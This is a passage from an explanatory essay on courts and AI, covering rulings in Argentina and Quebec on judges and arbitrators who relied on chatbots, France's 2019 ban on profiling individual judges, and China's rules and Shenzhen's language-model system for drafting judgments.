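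They then separated the judge's deliberation from the reasons he published. The Tribunal counted reading scholarship, looking up precedents, talking to colleagues and using tools as part of the intellectual work behind a judgment. That work is secret, and a judge does not have to account for the materials he adopted or discarded, because having to do so would threaten his independence. He owes the parties logical and verifiable reasons, and an appeal court's job is to review whether those reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent.

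The Tribunal agreed with the appeal court that judges may not delegate judging. It inferred that a decision must always be attributable to the judge who signs it, who answers for all of its contents. The appeal judges should therefore have accepted the reasons as the trial judge's own and examined them.

The court's own AI directives did not change the result. Judges have an official duty to follow them, including the requirement to anonymise data, but the directives regulate conduct and do not add to the code's grounds for nullity. A judge who ignores them may be held accountable, but that breach alone does not void the judgment.

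The Tribunal also did not accept that the leftover line proved delegation. In its view, a court that annuls a judgment because it cannot reconstruct how the judge wrote it is reviewing the tools used to write the decision instead of the decision itself.

The Tribunal sent the case back to a new appeal panel without upholding the conviction. The panel must decide the defence's original complaints about the footage, the expert and the sentence, which the appeal court never ruled on because it annulled the judgment first. Some are serious, such as whether a court may convict on a police officer's description of a video that nobody played.

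The Tribunal was right that the appeal judges had annulled a judgment over something they did not know, but its own reasoning has a gap. It required human control of AI to be real, critical and complete before the ruling, yet it left appeal courts no way to check this. It also did not discuss the provision that Estefanía had cited, under which delegating to subordinates invalidates the result. A signature shows who is responsible for a text, but a judge can be fully responsible for a decision that someone else made, which is what parties object to when they complain about delegation.

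### The award with invented authorities

In the Quebec case, Centre de Santé Osman, a company that runs housing for adults, claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health service for places it had kept available between 2019 and 2022. The governing agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The association representing Osman, ARIHQ, gave notice almost three years after the health service had refused to pay. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, whom the parties had chosen from a list of ten, dismissed the claim as too late.

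Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, and Justice Martin Sheehan did so on April 22, 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*. No state court appears to have annulled an award drafted by AI before, according to *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a Wolters Kluwer comment on the ruling.

Sheehan could not annul the award for legal error, because Quebec law allows annulment only on a closed list of grounds that does not include it. Sheehan also rejected the argument that a 90-day limit was contrary to public order, pointing out that Quebec's Court of Appeal had enforced a similar notice requirement against a contractor. Jeanniot could have supported his result with real authority, though another arbitrator had decided the same question differently.

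But the authorities Jeanniot cited in support of his own analysis were all fictitious. They were an article about time limits that nobody could find, three court decisions that do not exist, and an arbitration award that Quebec's legal publisher confirmed does not exist. The reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases. The other authorities he cited appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments. The health service argued that the court needed an expert to conclude that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because a civil court needs only to find a fact more likely than not.

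### Whoever decides must hear

The closed list of grounds includes failure to follow the agreed arbitral procedure. Neither the list nor the agreement mentioned chatbots, so Sheehan had to explain why using one could count as such a failure.

Sheehan explained that parties who choose an arbitrator for his knowledge and experience are entitled to have him decide. He added that writing reasons tests a decision, quoting the Court of Appeal's remark that a decision-maker who tries to justify a first impression often discovers that it was wrong.

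He also cited the English maxim "he who decides must hear". It follows from the rule that a court must hear both sides, because a party has not really had a hearing if the person who heard them doesn't decide the case. Barry Sookman (2026) traces the ruling to this principle. But Osman and ARIHQ had withdrawn a separate complaint that Jeanniot had denied them a hearing, so the maxim only helped define what the agreed procedure required. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the ruling more loosely as a finding of procedural unfairness.

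The rule against delegation allows an arbitrator to use researchers, clerks or translation aids, and to consult colleagues. But Sheehan required the arbitrator to remain responsible for writing the reasons, so that nobody could conclude that a third party had taken over the task.

An arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret supported the same conclusion. Quebec's Court of Appeal had explained that secrecy is meant to ensure that an award reflects only the arbitrators' opinion. Secrecy was therefore a reason to forbid outside help in Quebec, whereas the Chubut court had treated it as a reason not to inquire into such help. The two positions are compatible in theory, since a duty can exist even if nobody may check whether it was kept, but Quebec's is much better for a party who suspects a breach.

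### Sheehan's test and its limits

A breach of procedure does not automatically void an award. Sheehan first asked whether the breach was significant, which excludes a formal slip that caused no harm and could not have affected the outcome. He then weighed the nature of the breach, whether it damaged the integrity of the arbitration, and how far it influenced the award.

The invented authorities were central to the reasoning, so a party could reasonably think that Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had checked them. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result, and that this probably had an important effect. Sheehan annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

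The evidence was better than in Esquel, but it proves less than he concluded. The five invented authorities show that Jeanniot did not check them, but not that the program made the decision. He could have decided after the hearing that the notice was too late and then asked the program for supporting case law. The judgment records no explanation from him. An explanation might have made no difference, because Sheehan's argument about writing reasons applies even to an arbitrator who had already made up his mind.

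Sheehan distinguished several Canadian immigration cases in which applicants had complained about Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays application files. The federal court had rejected those complaints because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made each decision.

He also limited his ruling. A court might uphold an award if the arbitrator had used AI only a little or on a minor point, or if the citation errors had mattered less. He left open whether a court that can review the merits, on an ordinary appeal or in judicial review, could uphold a correct or reasonable decision despite the breach.

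Some lawyers, such as Blake (2026) in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, conclude from the case that decision-makers should keep AI out of their reasons altogether. That is safe advice for an arbitrator, who has little to gain from testing the limit, but it goes further than what Sheehan held.

### Cases that left the question open

The best-known American case ended before a court considered the arbitrator's conduct. John LaPaglia, a video game player from Connecticut, lost an arbitration in January 2025 against Valve, which runs the game store Steam. He asked a federal court in California to set aside the 29-page award, arguing that the arbitrator had relied heavily on text from ChatGPT or a similar tool and had combined claims without consent (Shmatenko, 2025, *5 Takeaways from LaPaglia v. Valve*).

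The court dismissed his petition on December 9, 2025 (Law360, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, 2025). It had no jurisdiction, because the petition raised no question of federal law and the sum in dispute was below the $75,000 needed for a case between citizens of different states. The court did not rule on the allegations about AI (LexisNexis, *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award*, 2026), so *LaPaglia* is no authority for or against arbitrators who use chatbots.

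A future challenger may do no better on the merits. Law professor David Horton, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), says U.S. courts can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct, bias or an arbitrator exceeding his powers, and generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning. Horton doubts that one hallucinated citation would be enough. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. If enacted, it would give challengers a clearer rule to cite.

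In South Africa's *FJL v TGO*, the High Court case from July 2026 about a judgment with false citations, one of the three judges discussed what judges' use of AI could mean for the constitutional right to have a court decide a dispute. The discussion was hypothetical because the court did not find that the judge who wrote the faulty judgment had used AI. The following month, in *Phillips v. Parlade*, a federal court in Nevada held that a judge was immune from being sued over her judicial work even if she had relied wholly on AI. Whether her judgment should stand is a separate question for an appeal.

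### Should a court review the process or only the reasons?

Several good arguments support the Chubut Tribunal's position. If a losing party could demand a judge's chat history, it is hard to see why he could not also demand her clerk's memos, her early drafts and her notes of conversations with colleagues. Judges would write defensively or stop asking for advice. Annulling a sound judgment also does harm, because witnesses have to testify again and a defendant may wait months in prison for the same result. An appeal court can already reverse a judgment that misstates the evidence or the law, so bad reasons do not need a special rule.

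Reviewing written reasons worked better as a check when only people could write judgments. A judge or clerk who coherently explained why the evidence proved burglary had almost certainly worked through that evidence, so a court that reviewed the text was also indirectly checking that somebody had thought about the case. A language model can produce a coherent explanation without anybody in the court having thought about the case, so the text is now weaker evidence that somebody did.

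Reviewing the reasons also leaves much unchecked. In the trial of Peter Novak, the invented burglar, the judge has to choose between the neighbour who recognised him and the sister who supports his alibi. An appeal court that did not hear the witnesses would probably accept a well-written judgment either way. If the judge let a program choose, the appeal court would find nothing wrong with the reasons, even though Novak had been denied what he needed most from the trial, a judge who decided which witness to believe.

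The courts in Chubut and Quebec disagreed partly because they had different powers of review. The Esquel appeal judges could examine the whole conviction, so they had another way to protect the defendant. Sheehan was not allowed to correct Jeanniot's legal reasoning. If he had also refused to look at the process, Osman and ARIHQ would have had no remedy for an award built on invented law. The case for letting a court ask where the reasons came from is stronger when the court can do less about bad ones.

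A court can also ask how a decision was made without examining the whole deliberation. The Colombian court asked the circuit judge what he had used ChatGPT for and who had made the decision, and the South African court relied on similar evidence from Reynolds. Neither court needed to know which arguments the decision-maker had found difficult. A sensible rule would allow such questions only when there is a concrete sign of delegation, such as a chatbot's message in the text or a string of hallucinated citations, and would void the judgment only if the answers were missing or unconvincing. On the facts known so far, the trial judge in Esquel should have had a chance to explain himself before anyone ordered a new trial.

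The drawback is that the main witness is the person under suspicion. A dated note of the judge's own conclusions, written before she opened the program, would be better evidence than her memory. Quebec's optional checklist for judges suggests keeping such a record. The saved chat could also help, although a court might have to read it privately to keep the judge's deliberations confidential.

### A flawless judgment that the judge did not write

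Suppose that Novak's judge hears the witnesses, uploads the case file and the transcript to a language model, asks it for a verdict with reasons, and signs the result without reading it. The verdict is guilty, and the reasons describe the evidence accurately, interpret "dwelling" correctly and cite only real cases.

Estefanía admitted that she and her colleagues would never have discovered the use of AI without the leftover line. In practice, reviewing the process catches judges who are careless or who disclose what they did. If a judge delegated everything, proofread the result and told nobody, every one of these courts would let the judgment stand.

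The courts differ only if the facts come out, for example because the judge admits them. Under the Colombian ruling, the conviction is invalid even if the judge disclosed that she used the program, because the program decided and she made no assessment of her own. The Esquel appeal judges would also annul it, since they annulled a judgment on much weaker evidence.

The Chubut Tribunal's answer is harder to predict. It treated deliberation as beyond review and the signature as settling whose decision it is, which suggests that Novak would lose. But it also required every decision to result from the judge's autonomous reasoning, and it reversed the annulment because nobody had shown that the program had replaced the judge's judgment, which an admission would show. A ruling for Novak seems to fit better with the Tribunal's position that judging cannot be delegated, especially since the province's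 code invalidates decisions that judges delegate to their staff.

In Quebec the answer might depend on whether the text was an arbitration award or a court judgment. An arbitrator who let a chatbot write the reasons would have deprived the parties of the person they chose, which is a serious breach. Under Sheehan's test, however, the effect on the result also matters, and it is hard to show that the result would have been different if the award is flawless. He might still annul it to protect the integrity of arbitration. He expressly left open the possibility that an appeal court could uphold an equally flawless judgment because it contains no error.

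The South African test from the Reynolds arbitration gives the clearest answer, at least for arbitrators. Under that test, a court would have set aside an award that Reynolds had merely signed, no matter how good it was.

Novak could object to his conviction even if the result and the reasons were correct, because the law gave the power to convict him to a particular judge, and she did not use it. This objection is stronger than the one based on the maxim about hearing. Although the judge who heard the witnesses didn't decide, the program had the full transcript, and appeal judges regularly decide cases from transcripts too. The objection about the judge's power would carry less weight in an arbitration where both parties had knowingly agreed to let a program decide.

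Novak can make the objection only if he learns what happened. Colombian judges must tell the parties that they used AI, while Brazilian judges may choose whether to mention it in the decision. The Chubut Tribunal held that judges need not record their tools in the judgment, so a defendant there would probably find out only if a judge again left a line of the chatbot's text in it by mistake.

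## Why did France forbid the profiling of judges?

Parties seldom find out how a judge reached a particular ruling, but they can look for patterns across hundreds of rulings. In 2019 the French Parliament made it a crime to look for such patterns in the rulings of individual judges. The law protects judges from such analysis but does not stop a court from handing any part of its work to a machine. People sometimes mistake it for a ban on machine judging.

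### What Article 33 forbids

The ban is in Article 33 of a broad justice reform, *Loi no 2019-222 du 23 mars 2019* (2019). It prohibits anyone from reusing the identity data of court clerks or *magistrats* (judges and, in the ordinary courts, prosecutors) with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their "real or supposed" professional practices. France has two court systems, so Parliament put the same sentence in two codes. Article L. 10 of the code of administrative justice covers the courts that hear disputes with public authorities, and Article L. 111-13 of the code of judicial organisation covers the civil and criminal courts.

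The penalties are those for an existing offence, the unlawful collection of personal data. They go up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine, and the data protection authority can also impose its own sanctions.

Courts must remove the names of parties and third parties before putting a judgment online, but they remove details that identify judges and clerks only if publishing them would threaten someone's safety or privacy. Readers can therefore usually see who decided a case, but they are not allowed to tally that judge's decisions.

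The table applies the ban to some likely uses of published judgments.

| Use | Under Article 33 |
|---|---|
| Reporting that a named judge decided a case | Lawful, though less clearly so if the report assesses how she usually decides |
| Calculating how often employees win unfair dismissal cases at one appeal court | Lawful |
| Ranking a court's judges by severity | Forbidden |
| Measuring how much the judges of one court differ, without publishing names | Probably forbidden, because the researcher needs the names to sort the rulings |
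| Having a program draft a judgment or propose a sentence | Not covered |

Statistics by court, chamber, subject or period are lawful because they don't depend on anyone's name. The textbook *Les institutions judiciaires* adds that people may analyse judgments with algorithms to make outcomes more predictable, as long as the processing neither aims at nor results in re-identifying the people concerned. The distinction is less clear when a small court has a single family judge, because the court's custody statistics describe her decisions alone, even if her name was never used to calculate them.

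Article 33 doesn't mention algorithms, and a student could break it by tallying one judge's sentences by hand. It also doesn't prohibit a judge from letting a language model decide whether Peter Novak, the invented burglar, is guilty, although other rules might well do so.

The government may have added to the confusion. In August 2018 the deputy Daniel Fasquelle, in *Algorithme justice*, asked how citizens could be sure that a ruling against them had not been produced by an algorithm. In its reply, the justice ministry cited the 1978 rule on profiles, which does concern the grounds of a ruling. It then mentioned the coming ban on ranking judges, which would not have helped those citizens.

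### SupraLegem's figures on expulsion cases

Michaël Benesty, a tax lawyer who wrote software in the evenings, had built a program to find the rare cases that the tax administration lost. In 2016 he used it to test rumours that French courts treated immigration cases unevenly. He looked at challenges to orders to leave the country and found that some judges and chambers rejected far more of them than others, and that the differences were stable from year to year. He describes the project in *How a Side Project Became a Crime (in France)*, written under his online name, pommedeterresautee.

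Benesty and a friend, the engineer Anthony Sypniewski, put the data, including the judges' names, on a free website called SupraLegem, where visitors could check the counts against the linked judgments. Before publishing anything, Benesty had sent his slides to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, but nobody answered. He later learned that the court's browser could not open the link. Judges complained within hours, his employer did not want to join a public row about "predictive justice", and the two men closed the site.

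*France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), by the law professors Langford and Madsen, calls the evidence of bias compelling because the sample was large and the courts assigned cases at random. It describes the cases as asylum decisions, though Benesty's first published analysis concerned orders to leave France. Benesty is more cautious and thinks the differences might point to a systemic problem if they persisted after accounting for the mix of cases.

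Suppose two judges each decide 100 challenges, and one rejects 90 while the other rejects 60. If the court assigned the cases at random, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. But if the first judge handled most of the urgent cases, and those claims were weaker, the gap might come entirely from the cases she was given. French courts also don't publish dissents, so a figure for the judge who presides over a panel of three may partly reflect the votes of the other two. Both problems call for better research, which would require the judges' names.

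### A commission that could not agree on names

While SupraLegem was in the news, the government was preparing to publish far more judgments. An act of October 2016 had required free online publication of court decisions, but Parliament had not discussed whether to include the judges' names. In May 2017 the justice minister asked the law professor Loïc Cadiet to lead a mission on how to apply the act. None of the twenty agreed recommendations in its report, Ministère de la Justice's *L'open data des décisions de justice* (2017), settles whether to include the names, because the members could not agree.

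The members who favoured keeping the names relied on the right to a fair trial, which includes a public judgment that identifies the judges. They also cited the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, under which society may hold every public official to account. French judges decide "in the name of the French people", so it would be odd to hide their names from the people. On this view, tools that analyse what judges do are a new form of democratic oversight.

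Opponents of naming judges worried mostly about how people would use the names. A second post by Benesty, *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, summarises what the judges' unions told the mission. The main union of ordinary judges, the USM, feared that comparisons would expose judges to pressure from the media and their superiors, and might affect their careers. The SJA, a union of administrative judges, complained that SupraLegem had sorted judges into those for and against foreigners. The union also expected more requests to remove judges from cases, and dubious attempts to link rulings to a judge's activity on social media. A third union, the USMA, wanted courts to remove the names of judges and clerks.

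The Syndicat de la magistrature wanted better protection for sensitive data but opposed removing judges' names, on the principle that judges should not hide. The unions were divided over removing the names, though several of them disliked SupraLegem.

Benesty told the mission that judges' names added nothing to the kind of analysis he was doing. That is true of his tax research, where he was looking for arguments that had worked, but names were necessary for the expulsion figures, since nobody can tell whether the judge makes a difference without knowing who decided each case.

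Parliament first considered stricter solutions. In October 2017 the Sénat passed a bill that would have required court decisions to be published in a way that prevented any risk of identifying judges, clerks or lawyers. A year later, in *Amendement no CL721*, the deputies Forteza and Belhamiti proposed to forbid any reuse of judges' names, while noting that no European country concealed them. Their amendment lapsed.

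The governing party proposed the wording that became law as a compromise. Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018), in *Amendement no 1425*, accepted that the names would normally stay visible but wanted to prevent rankings. Otherwise, they wrote, people might claim, for example, that one judge is harsher than another or that a judge finds for women more often than for men. The second example is odd, because a man about to appear before such a judge would have good reason to want to know this.

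### The Constitutional Council's decision

Opposition deputies challenged the ban before it took effect. They argued that knowing judges' practices would help people understand the case law better and make litigants more equal, so the ban violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial.

The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the ban in *Décision n° 2019-778 DC du 21 mars 2019* (2019). It explained that Parliament had wanted to prevent people from using personal data to profile judges and clerks. Such profiling could distort the working of justice by leading to pressure on them or to strategies for choosing a court. The Council held that the ban did not distinguish unjustifiably between litigants or upset the balance between the parties.

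The Council's argument about equality has some merit. Without the ban, an insurer with thousands of cases could afford detailed profiles of every judge, while an injured cyclist with one case probably could not. But the ban does not stop lawyers who appear in the same court every week from knowing which judges are strict, and their clients benefit from this. A free website like SupraLegem would have given the cyclist some of the same information.

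The argument that profiling judges would help litigants choose between courts is weaker. A party who can sue in either Lyon or Paris wants to know how each court decides such cases, and statistics by court remain lawful. Profiles of individual judges would help mainly with other tactics, such as asking for a judge's removal from a case or timing a claim to avoid her. These tactics are a concern because they would let a litigant influence who decides the case, which the principle of the natural judge is meant to prevent. Courts that assign cases by a fixed rule or at random already make some of these tactics difficult.

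The Council approved only the sentence that contains the ban and did not examine the next one, which sets the penalties. It also didn't discuss freedom of expression, because the deputies had not raised it against the ban. It added only that the ban breached no other constitutional requirement. Someone facing prosecution could probably still contest the penalties in France, and could take the argument about expression to the European Court of Human Rights.

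### The cost to research and to litigants

Langford and Madsen make that argument in detail. They accept that protecting the authority of the courts can be a legitimate aim, and that the European Court has allowed states to shield judges from destructive and essentially unfounded attacks. Their main complaint is that the ban is far too broad. Its words "evaluate" and "analyse" cover commercial rankings, but also statistical research and even ordinary legal scholarship, which often traces a doctrine to particular judges. Americans have studied their judges' behaviour since the 1940s, and newspapers regularly report the results.

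The judges' best reply is that profiling threatens their independence. A judge who learns that she rejects 90 percent of challenges while her colleagues reject 70 percent may start to allow a few more to avoid attention. If her original rejections were legally correct, the statistics have made her decisions worse. No minister has to order this, and she may not notice that she is doing it. Such pressure can go further when a judge's own superiors do the monitoring, as in China's courts.

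This is a good argument against publishing a league table, but a much weaker one against letting a university study whether outcomes depend on the judge and report the overall spread. Langford and Madsen ask what a researcher would now have to do to anonymise judges safely. The law's wording offers little reassurance, because a researcher who replaces "Judge Martin" with "Judge A" hides the judge's name from readers but has still used it to analyse her practices. Parliament could have allowed supervised research and kept the ban on naming and ranking. Instead, the law prevents the public from learning how large the differences between judges are, which people would need to know to decide whether the problem is serious.

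The ban can also hinder a fair hearing. A commenter under the Verfassungsblog post pointed out that a reasoned request to disqualify a judge has to include an analysis of her behaviour. A defence lawyer who suspected that a judge always followed a program's risk score would want to count her past rulings. In France that count could be a criminal offence, so the ban may make machine judging harder to detect, and it does nothing to stop it.

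Langford and Madsen also wonder whether France could arrest foreign academics who study French judges on international courts. It might be able to, because French criminal law can apply to an offence committed abroad if the offence carries a prison sentence and the victim is French. But prosecutors would have to decide the case was worth bringing, and a court might read the ban as covering only judgments of French courts, since it appears in the provisions on publishing them.

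The threat of prosecution can deter people from profiling judges even if no one is tried. Benesty concluded that repeating his analysis with names attached had become legally risky, and few universities or companies would want to risk a court case over the meaning of "analyse".

### Prediction software and child support

French judges were free to try prediction software themselves. In 2017 two appeal courts tested a commercial program on civil cases, and no ban was needed to keep it out of judges' work. Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), who studied the trial, note that the press reported it as a failure. According to the official account in the Sénat's *Expérimentation de la justice prédictive* (2022), the software needed significant improvement and added nothing for judges, who already had very good tools for analysing case law.

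The Constitutional Council blocked one transfer of judicial work in its 2019 decision. Article 7 of the reform would have let the offices that pay family benefits adjust child support, including amounts a judge had set, during a three-year trial. The offices would have followed a national scale, and parents could have appealed to a family judge.

The Council struck this down because the offices might not be impartial. They pay an allowance when a parent defaults on child support, so they could have a financial interest in the amount. They would also have had to assess changes in the parents' means and the child's residence. The Council objected to who would make the decision and did not criticise the use of a scale, so its reasoning leaves open whether a neutral body could do the same work, with or without software.

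### Online mediation and arbitration

Article 4 of the reform does limit machine decisions, though it applies to private services instead of courts. An online conciliation, mediation or arbitration service may not be based *solely* on algorithmic or automated processing of personal data. A service that uses such processing must tell the parties so explicitly and get their express consent. Any party may ask for the rules and main features of the processing. The operator must understand the system well enough to explain to that party, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case.

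Suppose a website settles deposit disputes between landlords and tenants. Under the French rule, it may use a program to propose that the landlord return €600 of a €900 deposit, if both sides consented to the program's use and a human arbitrator makes the award. It may not let the program run the whole service, even if both sides would prefer a cheap answer in five minutes. The American Arbitration Association's construction service keeps a human arbitrator, so it would probably satisfy the rule if the parties had consented.

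The word "solely" is as weak here as in European data protection law. The duty to explain is more demanding, because an operator who can't say why the program chose €600 breaches it even if people approved the figure. That could be a serious obstacle for a service built on a language model.

The rule refers to personal data, so a dispute between two companies over a late delivery might fall outside it. Parliament did not specify what happens to an award from a service that breaks the rule. Certification is voluntary for services. When deputies complained about this, the Council replied that the law merely offers certification and does not restrict anyone's access to a judge.

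### DataJust

A decree of March 2020 authorised the justice ministry to develop an algorithm called DataJust as a two-year experiment, using appeal court decisions from 2017 to 2019 on compensation for personal injury. The program was to extract the amounts victims had claimed and received for each kind of loss. The ministry hoped to use the results to evaluate policy, produce an indicative reference scale, help victims and insurers settle, and inform judges.

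This would have been advisory use, since judges could still have awarded more or less, but many lawyers objected. French law entitles victims to full compensation for their own loss, and the lawyers feared that an official scale would turn into a tariff. If it showed that courts usually award €10,000 for a certain wrist injury, a pianist might have to fight to get more than someone who rarely uses that hand. The dispute over COMPAS scores raised the same anchoring problem about prison terms. But judges and insurers already consult unofficial tables of past awards, and a scale based on thousands of decisions might be more accurate.

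The Conseil d'État rejected the legal challenges on December 30, 2021. It accepted that the ministry could process the data for these purposes, and the decree did not oblige any judge to follow the results. About two weeks later, news came out that the ministry had abandoned the project because injury cases involved too many variables for the available staff and money. The ruling still stands, so a government that wants to try again would need a new decree and a better program, but probably not a change in the law.

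## Does China's rule that only judges decide hold in practice?

Chinese courts have gone much further with software than France did with DataJust. Their programs search for similar cases, suggest sentences, draft judgments and warn when a ruling looks unusual. China's highest court nevertheless insists that only judges decide. Whether that holds in practice depends largely on how freely judges can disagree with the software.

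### What the top court wrote in 2022

The rule is in Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). However far the technology develops, AI may not replace a judge in deciding a case. Article 5 adds that:

- judicial personnel must make every ruling, and the court's adjudicating body must exercise the power to rule;
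- whoever decides the case bears the final responsibility for it;
- AI output may serve only as a reference, either for trying cases or for supervising and managing trials; and
- users may choose whether to use the tools, and may stop at any time.

Article 5's ban on replacing judges is more absolute than most refusals. It would exclude even a program that made fewer mistakes than any judge. Colombia's Constitutional Court, by contrast, based its objection to machine judges on the country's present institutions, which could change.

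The rule protects judges in general more than the judge who heard the case. Under Chinese law, the adjudicating body can be a single judge, a panel, or the court's adjudication committee. The committee is a group of senior judges who can decide a difficult case that others heard.

The broad permission to use AI output in supervising trials means that a program's opinion of a draft judgment may go to the judge's superiors, and Article 5 sets no limit on how much weight they give it. The right to refuse the tools does little to prevent this. A judge can write her judgment without the program, but if the head of her division uses it to check her draft, he is arguably the user, and she has no obvious way to opt out.

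Other articles promote the tools. Article 8 encourages courts to develop software that reviews evidence, finds laws and similar cases, assists with rulings and generates legal documents, partly to make judging more uniform. Article 10 encourages software for managing judges, including automatic checks for irregular conduct and *deviation warnings*, which are alerts that a draft ruling differs from those in similar past cases. The English translation is unclear about these warnings, but the Chinese original, the Supreme People's Court's *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), plainly refers to warnings about how far a ruling deviates. A court can therefore comply with the Opinions by leaving every decision to its judges, and still install software that reports judges whose rulings differ from those in similar cases.

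The Opinions are judicial policy, not a statute, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China*, a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice, describes them as a guideline for courts rather than an enforceable regulation. They don't specify what happens to a judgment if a judge lets a program decide it, or whether a court must tell the parties that it used AI. A judge who misused a program could still face discipline under the general law on judges, for instance if gross negligence led to a wrong judgment with serious consequences.

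### Searches, suggestions and warnings

A similar-case search extracts the main facts from a file and returns past rulings that resemble it. The system used by the High Court of Inner Mongolia reportedly draws on more than 120 million judgments. Since 2020 the Supreme People's Court has required judges to run a search in several kinds of case, including when there is no clear rule to apply or when a court leader requests a search. Chinese courts are not generally bound by earlier rulings, so the search can give past cases more influence than they formally have.

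Sentencing software goes further and proposes a sentence. In a drunk-driving case, the judge selects factors such as the driver's blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the program displays the average sentence in similar cases. The judge can disregard it. A district court in Shandong province introduced the first such program in 2006, so this practice is much older than language models.

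A deviation warning applies the same kind of prediction to a sentence the judge has already chosen. The Oxford survey describes a platform at the High Court of Jiangsu province that reads the case file, predicts a sentence, compares it with the actual one and calculates a deviation ratio. It issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold.

Suppose a Chinese court is sentencing Peter Novak, the invented burglar. The program predicts 24 months, but the judge drafts a sentence of 15 because Novak has found a job and she thinks he would lose it in prison. If the ratio is the 9-month gap divided by the prediction, it is 9/24, or 37.5 percent. With a threshold of 30 percent, her draft triggers a warning, but a 17-month sentence, with a ratio of about 29 percent, would not.

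The warning shows the court that the sentence is unusual. An unusually short sentence may result from a bribe or from a judge misreading the penalty. It may also be correct, because Novak's case has a feature that the program doesn't measure. The ratio is the same in every situation, so someone has to look at the case. The system's effect depends on who does that and what happens to the judge afterwards.

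The predictions could also become more influential over time. If judges respond to warnings by moving their sentences closer to the average, the next version of the program will learn from rulings that vary less. A sentence of 15 months would then look even more unusual, although nobody had decided it was wrong.

### Shenzhen's 744 cases per judge

The most ambitious system for helping judges is in Shenzhen, a technology hub next to Hong Kong, and uses language models adapted to legal work. The city's courts launched it on June 28, 2024, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a report in the business newspaper Yicai on how the city protects judicial fairness. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) lists the system's main stages as filing, document review, hearings and drafting, and reports that preparing a document now takes minutes instead of an hour.

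*AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports the court's announced results. The system covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases. In 2025 each judge handled an average of 744 cases, 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the average in Guangdong province.

Those numbers imply an increase from 495 cases to 744, or 50 percent, but they don't show how much of it the software caused. Courts across China concluded 8.9 percent more cases in 2025, so some increase was likely anyway. Courts also changed how they count cases that year. According to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual report to the national legislature, they began to register disputes before mediation rather than after it. The top court removed successfully mediated disputes from its national totals to keep the two years comparable. If Shenzhen did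 not do the same, part of its increase comes from the change in counting.

At 744 cases a year, a judge working 250 eight-hour days has about two hours and 40 minutes for each case, including the hearing. That may be plenty for an undisputed credit card bill, and judges have assistants, but it is not much for a contested trial. A judge under such pressure has a strong reason to accept a good draft, and the number of cases handled doesn't show whether she read it closely.

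The court said dozens more cities would adopt the system. By September 2026, the Supreme People's Court had built the system's functions into the national case-handling platform and was testing them in 23 courts in 11 provinces, according to Sina (2026), a Chinese news site. By then, Shenzhen had used the system in more than 600,000 cases.

### The judge decides and the model explains

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that Shenzhen's judges make an initial decision, the model then writes reasons for it, and the judges revise those reasons into the final judgment.

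Deciding the case before opening the program protects the judge's control over the outcome. If Novak's judge has already decided to convict him when she opens it, its draft cannot have anchored her decision. The courts that upheld Reynolds's award in South Africa and the ChatGPT judgment in Colombia relied on the same order of events.

When a judge decides first and a model then writes the reasons, the judge loses most of what they would have learned by writing. A model told to explain a conviction will do so whether or not the evidence is good. Suppose the judge has underestimated how much a flickering street lamp weakens a neighbour's identification of the defendant. The model's draft describes the identification as clear and consistent, and the judge, who already believed the neighbour, becomes more confident after reading it.

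Liu and Li expect this kind of effect. Citing behavioural science research, they argue that the sequence may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what judges already believe. Their own experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence, so the effect is plausible but not established.

They also expect the sequence to stay the same however good the models become, because judges will still be responsible for the result. That seems too strong. Being responsible gives a judge a reason to check the outcome, but she could check it after the model proposes it. If a future model offers a verdict with reasons, a judge with 744 cases a year will be tempted to start from that verdict.

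Liu has since helped to write rules against that. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), drafted for the Shenzhen court and three research institutions, is a guide to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a task in several steps. Under the guide, judges must expressly decide which evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and what the outcome is. Developers must stop agents from offering "judgment suggestions" or one-click conclusions, and must intercept users' requests for them. Agents must also stop for human confirmation at every key decision.

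The guide warns that judges could end up holding their core powers in name only. In one of its examples, a judge tells an AI agent to generate the judgment and skips the fact-finding and legal reasoning. The guide is stricter than the 2022 Opinions, which encourage software that assists with rulings and don't rule out letting it suggest an outcome. The guide serves as a reference for courts and developers and sets no penalty.

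It also requires systems to record the decision-making process as it happens. The record could show whether the judge had reached her own conclusion before the draft appeared. The courts in Colombia and Argentina had to infer this from the text of the ruling or the judge's own account. In China, however, the judge's superiors might also read the record.

### Explaining a deviation to one's superiors

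Luo, a legal researcher at New York University, examined this supervision through fieldwork and official documents. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, a 2026 summary of the research, Luo reports that judges who depart from the system's expected results must justify themselves to court leaders before proceeding. Some platforms also propose a correction. Officials inside the courts often define which cases count as similar, so a judge may have to explain why she departed from a comparison her superiors chose.

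One provincial high court described the change as a move from people watching people to "algorithm-watching-person". Judges at a court in Jiangsu, where a program drafts whole judgments from templates, told Luo that the result was "multiple-choice justice", with little room for their own views.

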